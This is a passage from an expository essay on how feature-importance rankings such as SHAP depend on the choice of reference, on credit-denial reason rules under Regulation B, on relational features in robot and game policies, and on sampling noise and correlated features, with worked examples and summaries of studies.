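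Many tools use something like the average of all cases as their default reference, but that average depends on which cases are included. If the lender advertised to students next month, the average credit history would fall, and our applicant's history might no longer rank first, even though neither the applicant nor the model had changed. Two lenders with the same formula would also rank the features differently for the same person if their other customers differed.

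Främling proposes a reference that does not depend on the average customer. His method finds the lowest and highest output the model can produce when one feature varies and the others stay fixed. It then places the actual output between those limits on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses 0.5 as the reference for every feature. He argues that people can understand 0.5 because it means something like "averagely good".

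For a linear model this amounts to comparing each feature with the middle of its range. Suppose income runs from 0 to 10, debt from 0 to 10 and history from 0 to 40, so the midpoints are 5, 5 and 20. Converted back into points, our applicant's contributions are

- income: 2 × (4 − 5) = −2
- debt: −3 × (4 − 5) = +3
- history: 1 × (2 − 20) = −18

History comes first. But another lender might use the same formula in a country where nobody has more than six years of credit history. The midpoint would then be 3, history would get −1 and debt would come first. Främling calls his reference independent of the data, which is true of the number 0.5, but he suggests taking the ends of the range from the training data when nobody has set them in advance. The midpoint can also be an odd point of comparison. Our applicant's debt counts in their favor here, although they owe more than the average applicant.

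A better reference might avoid these faults, but people would still ask different questions. Merrick and Taly give the example of grading software that awards a student's work a B+. The student probably wants to know why it wasn't an A−, so the right reference is work that got an A−. Comparing it with the class average would mostly answer a different question. Similarly, someone refused a loan may want to know how they differ from people who narrowly got one, while a manager watching for changes in the customer base would learn more from a comparison with all applicants.

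Merrick and Taly want the person who receives an explanation to choose the reference deliberately. This is good advice for an analyst who runs the software, but it is less helpful to a loan applicant, who usually receives only the result, after the lender has chosen the reference.

One test changed the reference for a model that predicts whether Lending Club borrowers will default. The model gave a high-income applicant a default risk of 0.28, which was too high for approval under a rule that accepts 15% of applications. Positive contributions raise the predicted risk, so they count against the applicant.

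| Feature | Against all applicants | Against accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The change is smaller than in the invented loan example, because the same two features lead both lists. The lists differ in whether the other three features appear to matter at all. Someone who saw only the first column would think the applicant's credit score had nothing to do with the rejection. The result comes from one applicant and a model with five features, so it doesn't show how often a new reference would change the top of a lender's list.

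A standard reference makes most sense where everyone asks the same question, but the chart should still be labelled with the reference used. Lenders' reasons for refusing credit are a good test case, because their purpose is fixed and the law addresses the comparison.

### Reasons for refusing credit under Regulation B

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 and extended in 1976, prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant a statement of the specific, principal reasons, or tell them how to get one. The guidance on selecting those reasons dates from 1982, when the Federal Reserve Board was responsible for the regulation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over in 2011.

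The official interpretation of section 1002.9(b)(2), in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, doesn't require a particular number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one with no obvious connection to repayment, such as the age of the applicant's car.

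The interpretation names two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. In both, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below a group's average score for that factor. The group can be either

- applicants whose total score was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or
- all applicants.

A lender may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either of these.

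The two comparisons give different reasons in the loan example. The applicant gets 8 points for income, −12 for debt and 2 for history. People who just passed average 16, −6 and 3, so the applicant falls short by 8 on income, 6 on debt and 1 on history. All applicants average 8, −9 and 8, which gives shortfalls of 0, 3 and 6. A lender that states two reasons would list income and debt under the first method, and history and debt under the second. Either notice would follow one of the named methods. Under the second, the lender couldn't give income as a reason, because the applicant has no shortfall on income.

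The applicant has little chance of noticing the difference, because the interpretation doesn't require the notice to name the comparison group or to state how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the interpretation's own example, a notice may give the reason as "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people could guess that their residence was too short, but with a factor like "number of accounts" they might not know whether they had too many or too few.

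The wording assumes a scorecard that awards separate points for each factor. A neural network has no such points, so a lender using one has to estimate each factor's contribution another way. SHAP values are a natural choice, because for a simple formula like this lender's they equal the shortfalls with the sign reversed. But the interpretation doesn't mention SHAP, and it would be hard to check that SHAP's results for a neural network were "substantially similar" to those of the two named methods, since those methods require separate points.

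The lender's choice of reference could also matter here. If the lender compares our applicant with one who has zero on every feature, only debt lowers our applicant's score, so the notice would give debt as the only reason. Neither of the two named methods produces that result.

The CFPB later addressed complex models in two circulars, policy statements for the authorities that enforce consumer finance law. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must state specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. According to CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022), the agency wrote that lenders could not excuse themselves because their technology was "too complicated, too opaque in its decision-making, or too new".

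The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), covers the checklist of common reasons on the agency's sample forms. Lenders are not allowed to tick the closest item if it isn't the real reason. For example, if an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. The circular adds that specific reasons matter more because lenders don't have to explain how a factor relates to the decision.

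A footnote in the same circular describes a related law that comes even closer to requiring an importance ranking. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses credit partly because of a credit score must disclose the key factors that lowered the score, normally no more than four, in order of importance. These factors explain the credit score, which may be only one input to the lender's decision, so listing them doesn't satisfy the separate duty to give reasons for the refusal.

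The CFPB withdrew both circulars in a Federal Register notice of May 12, 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It gave general reasons, including a new policy of issuing guidance only when it is necessary and makes compliance easier. The CFPB also criticised some past guidance for going beyond the law, but neither circular was among its specific examples, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". Because the circulars were guidance, withdrawing them did not change the Act or Regulation B.

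The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, ended liability under the regulation for lending policies that have a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory intent. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Two organisations sued over these three changes on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). None of them concerns the reasons for a refusal, and the CFPB's web page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists notices of refusal among the topics covered. The law firm Hudson Cook describes the notice requirements as "fully intact" in *Sharpen Your Edge Highlights from the Data Edge*. Lenders that use AI therefore still have to give specific and accurate reasons.

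From January 1, 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to show customers all the data an AI system used to deny them a loan, and to let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). Our applicant could then check that the lender had the right income, debt and credit history. They would also need the averages of the group the lender compared them with to work out why credit history ranked above income.

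## Features that describe a distance or relation to an object

A relational feature describes one thing relative to another, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a laptop, whereas every feature in the lender's model describes the applicant. A relational feature's name can leave out one or both of the things it relates, so a reader may know which feature ranks first without knowing what it refers to.

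Relational features are common in robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs. Many of these learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. The agent ends up with a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built game-playing agents that use relations between objects, which they call crucial for many such tasks. This design helped them find and fix a previously unknown mismatch between what an agent had learned in the game Pong and what they wanted it to learn.

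The usual explanation tools also work on policies. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an analyst who applies SHAP to a policy treats the situation as the input and the action as the output, and a feature's score then varies over time. *ReShap* (2026), a recent example, calculates a SHAP value for every feature in each situation.

### A robot carrying a cup

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee across a table that holds a laptop and a vase, and a chart of feature importances for its policy ranks "distance to object" first. A reader might conclude that the robot is careful around the laptop. The chart supports this only if the object is the laptop, the distance is measured from a relevant part of the robot, and the policy favours larger distances.

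Watching a robot move may not be enough to tell which object it is avoiding. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, simulated a table on which a robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. They gave four learning models examples of the arm moving away, and all four learned to avoid the area around both objects instead of just the laptop. When they kept the arm's motion the same and moved the laptop instead, one of the four learned something close to the right rule. They generated the examples themselves and tested no human observers, but a person who saw only the arm moving away from both objects would face the same ambiguity.

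Even "distance to laptop" can refer to several measurements. Suppose the laptop is 30 cm wide, and the hand is 40 cm to one side of its centre and 30 cm higher. The arm reaches across the laptop, so the elbow is closer to the laptop than the hand is.

| Measurement | Distance |
|---|---|
| Hand to laptop's centre, ignoring height | 40 cm |
| Hand to laptop's centre, in a straight line | 50 cm |
| Hand to laptop's nearest edge, ignoring height | 25 cm |
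| Elbow to laptop's centre, ignoring height | 10 cm |

Researchers measure the distance to an object in different ways. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) measures it from the hand of a cup-carrying arm. With this measurement, a robot could keep its hand well away from a laptop while its elbow passed right over the keyboard. Ngui and colleagues give one of their models the distances to both the object's centre and its edge.

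The ranking also omits the direction of a feature's effect. Suppose one robot adds 3 points to a path's score for each centimetre between its hand and the laptop, and another subtracts 3. If the reference distance is 25 cm, the SHAP values follow the same rule as the lender's.

| Robot | Hand to laptop | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers to be far away | 40 cm | 3 × (40 − 25) = +45 |
| Prefers to be close | 40 cm | −3 × (40 − 25) = −45 |
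| Prefers to be close | 10 cm | −3 × (10 − 25) = +45 |

A chart that drops the signs has a bar of 45 in all three cases. Even with the sign, the reader can't tell whether the robot prefers to be far away or close, because either preference can produce +45. The reader also needs the actual distance and the reference distance.

Whether a distance matters can also depend on the situation. In another test by Ngui and colleagues, the robot should avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. Readers couldn't tell from a high global rank for "distance to laptop" that the distance is irrelevant when the cup is closed.

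### When the object changes

"Distance to the nearest car" is a clearer name, but which car is nearest can change from moment to moment. Suppose a self-driving car also has a feature that indicates whether the nearest car is ahead or behind. The last column below shows how much "distance to the nearest car" contributes to the policy's score for accelerating.

| Moment | Car ahead | Car behind | Distance to nearest car | SHAP value |
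|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 m | 30 m | 12 m (ahead) | −6 |
| 2 | 20 m | 18 m | 18 m (behind) | +1 |
| 3 | 35 m | 10 m | 10 m (behind) | +8 |

The average size is 5, and the global chart has a single bar of that length. The bar combines a reason to hold back from the car ahead with a reason to pull away from the car behind. At the first moment, the car behind could be anywhere beyond 12 m without changing the feature, so we can't tell from the score at that moment how the policy would respond to that car.

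A chart can have the same problem even when the policy has separate information about each car. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that drives through an intersection and observes up to fifteen vehicles. They translated its behaviour into if-then rules and measured a feature's importance by how often it appeared in the rules' conditions. The most important features were the distances to other vehicles, which they split into "is far" and "is close", and whether a vehicle was crossing the intersection. Their chart groups all the vehicles together, so it doesn't show which one mattered.

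The rules themselves are more specific. In a game where two defenders keep an opponent away from a target, one defender's rule is to move down if the opponent is to the south and at most 10 units away. The rule identifies the object, the direction and the distance.

A label in these rules can refer to different objects. "Agent_0" means the opponent in a defender's rules and a defender in the opponent's rules. Veronese and colleagues average importance over all three players, so the bar for "agent_0" combines both meanings. The rules are also approximations, and in a warehouse game their agreement with the agents' actions peaked at almost 30% by the researchers' own measure. The study did not test whether people understood the rules.

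### Distance and proximity

An engineer could replace "distance to laptop" with "proximity to laptop" without changing how the robot behaves. Let proximity be 100 minus the distance in centimetres. For the robot that prefers to be far away,

3 × distance = 300 − 3 × proximity

When the feature is proximity instead of distance, the coefficient changes from +3 to −3, but the SHAP value stays the same. A distance of 40 cm is a proximity of 60, and the reference distance of 25 cm is a proximity of 75, so the SHAP value is −3 × (60 − 75), which is still +45. Someone who mistook the −3 for the coefficient of distance would conclude that the robot prefers to be close to the laptop.

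Readers can misread colours in the same way. Many SHAP plots use red for high values of a feature and blue for low ones. When the hand is far from the laptop, the dot is red on a plot of distance but blue on a plot of proximity. Some readers may also take red to mean danger, which fits high proximity but not a large distance.

People in other fields have had trouble with similar wording. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) describes studies in which child welfare screeners saw how each feature contributed to a predicted risk score. Labels such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE" confused them, even though people had chosen the features by hand and written them in ordinary language. *Pyreal* (2023), a software tool that produces readable explanations, instead uses sentences such as "The child does not have a sibling". A robot's chart could similarly state that the hand is 40 cm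 from the laptop and that this counts in favour of the path.

### Near objects and important objects

A nearby object is not necessarily important. The robot's hand might be 5 cm from a vase that its policy ignores and 40 cm from a laptop that determines its path. Two features with nearly equal scores may also concern objects at opposite ends of a room.

*Immersive Explainability* (2025) tested whether people could identify the objects that mattered to a robot's navigation policy. Twenty-four people in virtual reality ranked five objects by importance under four conditions, with or without outlines around the important objects and with or without a display of the robot's laser scans. The researchers compared these rankings with one based on the policy's importance scores. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.52 with outlines and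 0.42 without. If there were no ties, participants ordered an average of about 7.6 of the ten pairs of objects correctly with outlines and 7.1 without.

The researchers suggest that people who saw no outlines may have ranked nearer objects as more important. The outlines helped a little, but they came from the same scores as the correct ranking, so the test mainly measured whether people could read the outlines. The outlines also didn't show the sign of each score, which indicates whether an object attracted or repelled the robot. They had no significant effect on trust.

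*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier method that kept the sign of each object's effect. The researchers took an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man, covered one object at a time with the background colour, and recorded how the agent's expected future reward changed. They marked the object as good if the expected reward fell and bad if it rose. Forty people then judged whether maps of these scores matched short clips of the game, and were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The maps did no better than ordinary screenshots at helping people predict the next move.

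### Explanations that name a consequence

The argument that vague object names mislead readers is so far based on analysis of the names. These experiments compared whole explanations that differed in several ways, so they can't isolate the effect of naming the object. None of them tested a ranking with "distance to object" on one group and the same ranking with "distance to laptop" on another.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) had 124 people without AI training watch an agent choose what to attack in a strategy game. One group saw maps of the parts of the game that influenced the agent. Another saw bars that split the agent's expected future score by consequence, such as damage to an enemy fort or a friendly one. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither. The group with both described the agent's reasoning significantly better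 than the group with neither. Only eight people noticed that the agent predicted penalties for harming friendly forts even when it was attacking enemies, and all eight had seen the bars.

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) generate explanations that name both the object and its consequence. They trained extra models alongside an agent, each estimating the influence of one source of reward or penalty. To explain a choice, their program compares these influences along the agent's route and a route the user expected. It then generates a sentence explaining, for example, that the other route passes near dangerous blue obstacles and that the agent's own feels safer.

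In one study, 81 people predicted whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. The researchers made sure everyone's first prediction was wrong, then counted how many people got the next two right.

| Explanation | What it showed | Both predictions right |
|---|---|---|
| Experiential | The dangerous object and a comparison of routes | 18 of 21 (86%) |
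| Numerical | The average expected reward for each route | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Heat map | The expected reward at each position | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| None | The agent's actual choice only | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically significant. The experiential explanation named the object, stated the danger and used words instead of numbers, and any of these could have helped. One participant who received it still asked "what makes the purple circles feel safer than the blue squares".

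Merker and colleagues' study comes closest to testing the label itself. Twelve people guided a real robot arm to show it how to carry a mug, each under three conditions. The robot either asked for a demonstration without giving guidance, first performed the movement it rated best, or named a feature it was uncertain about, such as distance to the laptop. The robot had not learned the named feature well, which is different from the feature ranking high in importance.

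The robot's learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its own movement. However, the learning program gave extra weight to the uncertain feature only when the robot had named it. When the researchers used the same weighting for all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

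The name was also ambiguous. Merker and colleagues report that some participants took "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than they had in the other conditions. Others moved as far away as possible. The standard deviation of participants' average distance scores was 0.137 when the robot named the feature, compared with 0.062 without guidance. Everyone knew which object was meant and that the robot should stay away from electronics, but they disagreed about how far. The researchers suggest showing the intended behaviour alongside the feature's name.

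### Testing what a reader understands

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose four measures of how well a person understands the features a robot's reward depends on:

- Free response: the person describes what the robot considers and how important each factor is.
- Feature selection: the person picks the relevant features from a list and gives them weights.
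- Preference: the person picks the best of several paths, and the score is the share of correct choices.
- Best demonstration: the person shows the path they think is best, and the score is its reward divided by the reward of the robot's best path.

The first two measures use the same formula, which divides the number of features and pairwise comparisons that the person and the robot have in common by the number that appear in either set. Suppose a robot's features, in order of weight, are distance to people, distance to the laptop and tilt of the cup. Its set contains those three features and the three comparisons between them. A person who answers "people, laptop, height above the table" shares two features and one comparison with the robot. Nine different items appear in the two sets, so the score is 3/9, or about 0.33.

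Sanneman and Shah add the first two scores to measure knowledge of the features, the last two to measure knowledge of the resulting behaviour, and all four to get an overall score. They planned an experiment with these measures, but the 2021 paper has no results.

The behavioural measures would be especially useful for relational features. If a researcher compares weights only by size, a person could rank all three features correctly and score 1 while believing that the robot is supposed to stay near laptops. The mistake would become obvious if that person demonstrated the best path, because they would steer the cup towards the laptop.

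## Close scores and correlated features

Suppose a chart of global importance gives debt a score of 0.31, income 0.30 and savings 0.05. Readers who see only the ranking can't tell that debt and income are nearly tied while savings is far behind. Even readers who see the scores can't tell whether debt would still rank first with a different sample of applicants, or after the lender retrained the model.

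When the order is uncertain because the analyst used too few cases, more data would settle it, but more data may not help when two features carry the same information.

### Ranks that change with the sample

A global SHAP score is an average over cases, so it depends on which cases the analyst uses. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) trained a single model of bicycle rentals, drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations and ranked the features by SHAP in each sample. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples. Another, with the month and the working-day indicator swapped, appeared in 29.1%.

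Their method gives each feature an interval of possible ranks. It starts from the table of scores behind the averages, which has a row for each case and a column for each feature. For every pair of features, a program subtracts one column from the other and calculates

t = average difference ÷ (standard deviation of the differences ÷ √n)

where n is the number of cases. A large t means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Subtracting case by case matters because a small gap can be very consistent if the two scores rise and fall together.

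The program tests each pair in both directions, so four features need twelve tests. If each test had a 5% chance of a false result, the chance of at least one across all twelve could be much higher. Holm's procedure, a standard correction, therefore requires the smallest p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance) to be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails.

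The program then counts the results. With rank 1 as the most important, a feature's possible ranks run from

best rank = 1 + number of features shown to score higher

to

worst rank = number of features − number shown to score lower

Neuhof and Benjamini number the ranks the other way round, from the least important upwards.

Suppose the lender calculates scores for 100 applicants, and credit history has an average score of 0.27.

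| Pair | Average difference | Standard deviation | t | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt − income | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.5 | No |
| Income − history | 0.03 | 0.20 | 1.5 | No |
| Debt − history | 0.04 | 0.10 | 4.0 | Yes |
| History − savings | 0.22 | 0.20 | 11.0 | Yes |
| Income − savings | 0.25 | 0.20 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Debt − savings | 0.26 | 0.20 | 13.0 | Yes |

A t of 4.0 gives a p-value of about 0.00006, well below the limit of 0.05/9 for the fourth-smallest p-value. A t of 1.5 gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is above the next limit, 0.05/8, so the procedure stops there.

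| Feature | Score | Features shown to be higher | Features shown to be lower | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.31 | None | History, savings | 1 to 2 |
| Income | 0.30 | None | Savings | 1 to 3 |
| History | 0.27 | Debt | Savings | 2 to 3 |
| Savings | 0.05 | Debt, income, history | None | 4 |

An analyst who has to name the top feature should name both debt and income, since either could be first. History could also be in the top two. Debt clearly scores higher than history, but income's score can't be distinguished from either of theirs, so the three features can't be sorted into separate tied groups.

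The guarantee covers all the intervals together, so in at least 95% of samples, every feature's true rank should lie within its interval. The true rank is the rank that this model and this importance score would give with unlimited cases, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the score measures what the reader cares about.

Neuhof and Benjamini tested the method on simulated scores. The intervals were meant to contain all the true ranks 90% of the time but did so almost 100% of the time, so they are wider than they need to be. A simpler method, which resampled the cases and recorded how the ranks varied, fell short of that target in some of the simulations. Neuhof and Benjamini's guarantee can also fail when a few cases have extremely large scores.

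Features that a model doesn't use get very wide rank intervals. In a dataset with 118 features, 31 had a score of zero, so each could have any rank from 88 to 118. For the features a model does use, more cases make the intervals narrower. With enough applicants, the lender could establish that debt scores higher than income, but the gap might still be only 0.01, so readers need the scores as well as the intervals.

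### Ranking only the top features

Often only the top of a ranking matters. A genetic study may find hundreds of variants linked to a disease, while a laboratory can afford to test only a few dozen. In *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking*, Chen, Tang and Allen (2025) argue that scoring every feature with equal care wastes data and computing time on features that nobody will follow up.

RAMPART trains many small models, each on a random subset of the cases and features. It ranks the features within each model, averages each feature's ranks, drops the lower half of the list and repeats the process with the rest. With 64 features and a target of eight, it ranks all 64, keeps 32, then 16, then 8, and ranks those eight once more. Features near the top therefore go through the most comparisons.

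Chen and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the correct order with high probability under certain conditions. These include that no two of the top features tie, and that when two features appear in the same small model, the more important one ranks higher more than half the time. Two identical features would break both conditions, but the procedure would still put one above the other. The ranking also describes importance across many small models, which may differ from importance in the model that somebody uses.

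Goldwasser and Hooker published a different approach in 2025, which tests the top ranks for statistical significance one pair at a time. Chen and colleagues object that it assumes normally distributed, independent scores, which are rare in practice.

### Close scores in a single prediction

The scores for one prediction can be close too. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far SHAP values could move if the training data included a few more cases. A decision tree sorts cases into groups called leaves with a series of yes-or-no questions. Its prediction for a new case is the share of training cases in the same leaf that had the outcome.

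If 20 of the 60 people in a leaf had diabetes, the prediction is 20/60, or 0.333. Adding one person whose diagnosis is unknown would change it to 20/61 (0.328) or 21/61 (0.344). Each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaves' predictions, so a program can calculate its lowest and highest possible values.

Zhu and colleagues did this for a patient whom a tree predicted not to have diabetes. They allowed two extra cases and placed them where they would change each score most.

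| Feature | Size of SHAP value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma glucose | 0.137 | 0.133 to 0.141 |
| Body mass index | 0.130 | 0.122 to 0.135 |
| Age | 0.059 | 0.053 to 0.073 |

The ranges for glucose and body mass index overlap, but both are well above the range for age, so these are the top two features wherever the extra cases fall. Zhu and colleagues suggest presenting them as a tier above the rest. When they averaged over random placements instead of taking the worst, the ranges narrowed to 0.135–0.138 for glucose and 0.128–0.131 for body mass index. The ranges no longer overlapped, and glucose came first. How certain the order looks therefore depends on how cautious the analyst is.

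Overlapping ranges don't prove that the order could reverse. The lowest score for glucose and the highest for body mass index may require different extra cases that couldn't both occur. Zhu and colleagues point this out and recommend calculating the range of the difference between two features' scores instead. But in their experiments they used the simpler comparison of separate ranges, so glucose may have come first in every scenario they allowed.

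They also kept the tree's splits fixed. A tree retrained on slightly different data might split on different features, especially if two features carried much the same information.

### Three formulas with the same predictions

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income as both an annual and a monthly figure. An analyst standardises both columns by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, which makes them identical. Let x₁ and x₂ be the standardised annual and monthly incomes, and x₃ the standardised length of credit history, which is unrelated to income. For any given applicant, the three formulas below give the same score, but a different feature has the largest coefficient in each.

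| Formula | Annual income | Monthly income | Credit history | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + 1.5x₃ | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | Annual income |
| 2x₂ + 1.5x₃ | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | Monthly income |
| x₁ + x₂ + 1.5x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Credit history |

The average sizes of the SHAP values give the same rankings if the program fills in each feature separately and the standardised features have similar distributions. These conflicting lists all come from one method, and each is correct for its own formula, unlike when different explanation methods disagree.

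More data can't show which formula is right, because all three agree about every applicant. So does any other formula of the form

a × x₁ + (2 − a) × x₂ + 1.5x₃

With a = 10, this is 10x₁ − 8x₂ + 1.5x₃, where both income columns rank far above credit history.

Splitting a coefficient equally between two copies of a feature halves each SHAP score but cuts each permutation score to a quarter. If the outcome follows the formula apart from random noise, shuffling annual income raises the squared error by 2 × 2² = 8 under the first formula in the table, but by only 2 × 1² = 2 under the last. Shuffling credit history raises it by 4.5 under all three.

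The training algorithm determines how importance is divided among correlated features. Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Local MDI+* that decision trees typically choose one of several correlated features for an early split, which raises its score and lowers the others. They simulated 250 cases with 100 features, only six of which affected the outcome. Those six belonged to a group of 50 correlated features, and the other 50 were independent noise.

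When the correlation was strong, LIME and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, on average ranked the independent noise above the six real signals. The test was difficult because the signals explained only 10% of the variation in the outcome. The researchers' own method still ranked the signals first. It treats the trees' splits as inputs to a linear model and penalises large coefficients.

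Liang and colleagues also trained five random forests with different random seeds on each of twelve datasets. For each case, they counted how many different features ranked near the top across the five forests. If each forest picks ten features, the total can range from 10, if they all agree, to 50. Their method had the lowest totals, so its rankings were the most stable. But a program that always listed the features alphabetically would be perfectly stable too, even though its lists would have nothing to do with the model.

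### Why one ranking can't fit every model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of correlated features can't have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts it higher too.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model in the class, such as all the models that one training procedure could produce.
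- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other, with no ties.

The proof assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, at least one model scores the first higher and at least one scores the second higher. The paper calls this the Rashomon property.

Of the lender's two income columns, annual income scores higher than monthly income in the formula 2x₁ + 1.5x₃ and lower in 2x₂ + 1.5x₃. A complete ranking must put one of them higher, and a stable ranking must put the same one higher for both formulas. Putting annual income higher is unfaithful to the second formula, and putting monthly income higher is unfaithful to the first, so a ranking cannot be complete, stable and faithful at once.

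The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The proof is only four lines long, because a stable ranking is by definition a single list for many models, and one list can't match models that disagree. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often good models disagree, and by how much.

To estimate the size of the effect, Caraker and colleagues analysed gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. Whichever correlated feature the first tree uses gets the credit for the information they share. If two standardised features have a correlation of ρ, only 1 − ρ² of the second feature's variance remains once the first is known. The researchers assume that the number of splits on each feature follows the same proportion, so the ratio between the two is

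1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

When two features have a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio of splits on the favoured feature to splits on the other is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9²) = 1 ÷ 0.19 = 5.26. Of every 100 splits on the two features, 84 would use the favoured one and 16 the other. Researchers then counted the splits in models trained on simulated data with 30 random seeds.

| | Ratio at correlation 0.3 | Ratio at correlation 0.9 |
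|---|---|---|
| Idealised formula | 1.10 | 5.26 |
| Trees 1 level deep | 1.28 | 1.99 |
| Trees 3 levels deep | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| Trees 6 levels deep | 1.65 | 1.90 |
| Trees 10 levels deep | 2.23 | 2.49 |

The formula's ratio is two to four times as high as the measured ratios at a correlation of 0.9 and too low at 0.3. With the deepest trees, the measured ratio is nearly the same at both correlations, so most of the imbalance must have a cause other than correlation.

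The formula assumes that a split captures all of a feature's signal, but Caraker and colleagues calculate that one split captures at most about 64% of the variance of a normally distributed feature. They describe their ratios as order-of-magnitude predictions. The impossibility proof doesn't depend on the formula. Even a ratio of 1.30 is enough to put a feature first in one model and second in the next.

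### How often rankings change after retraining

Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on a dataset of breast tumours in which two measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98. Their order in the ranking reversed 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, reversed only 2% of the time because one feature was clearly more important.

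In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, no correlated pair of features was unstable. The borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions as length of credit history did.

The researchers also trained 20 boosted models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5 and called a pair unstable if its less common order appeared in more than 10% of the models, or at least three of the 20. They found at least one unstable pair in 52 datasets, or 68%. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

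The survey counted reversals anywhere in the list, so the 68% doesn't measure how often the top feature changes, although Caraker and colleagues write in their introduction that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets. A dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs would count as unstable if the features in 40th and 41st place swapped.

The paper also calls the figure a conservative lower bound, because 20 models can fail to reveal an unstable pair. If a pair's less common order appears in 10% of all the models that training could produce, it has only a 32% chance of appearing in at least three of the 20. Elsewhere, the paper gives this chance as 60%, which is correct for a pair that reverses in 15% of models.

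Chance can also make the survey's figure too high. A pair that reverses in only 5% of models is stable by the researchers' definition, but it still has a 7.5% chance of reversing in at least three of 20. A dataset with ten such pairs would have a 54% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. The 68% figure could therefore be too low or too high.

### Explaining one model or many

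A person who asks about one deployed model may not need a stable ranking. If the lender uses 2x₁ + 1.5x₃, annual income comes first, credit history second and monthly income last, with a score of zero. This ranking is faithful and complete. It would be wrong for 2x₂ + 1.5x₃, but the lender doesn't use that formula. The difference can matter in practice, because if the lender stopped recording monthly income, only 2x₁ + 1.5x₃ would still work.

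Caraker and colleagues hold that an explanation of what a specific model learned must be faithful, while an explanation of what a class of models learns must be stable. They say their theorem describes the whole set of good models, not a single deployed one. A fixed training procedure with a fixed seed gives the same ranking every time. When they turned off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a boosting program, all 50 models gave identical rankings, whatever the seed.

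Some of their practical claims ignore this distinction. They say that using SHAP to check whether a model relies on a proxy for race, such as zip code, can amount to a coin flip, because two auditors could train the same type of model on the same data with different seeds and reach opposite conclusions. But those auditors would be studying different models, and both would be right if one model relied mainly on zip code and the other on income. An auditor who has access to the deployed model can examine it directly, without retraining it.

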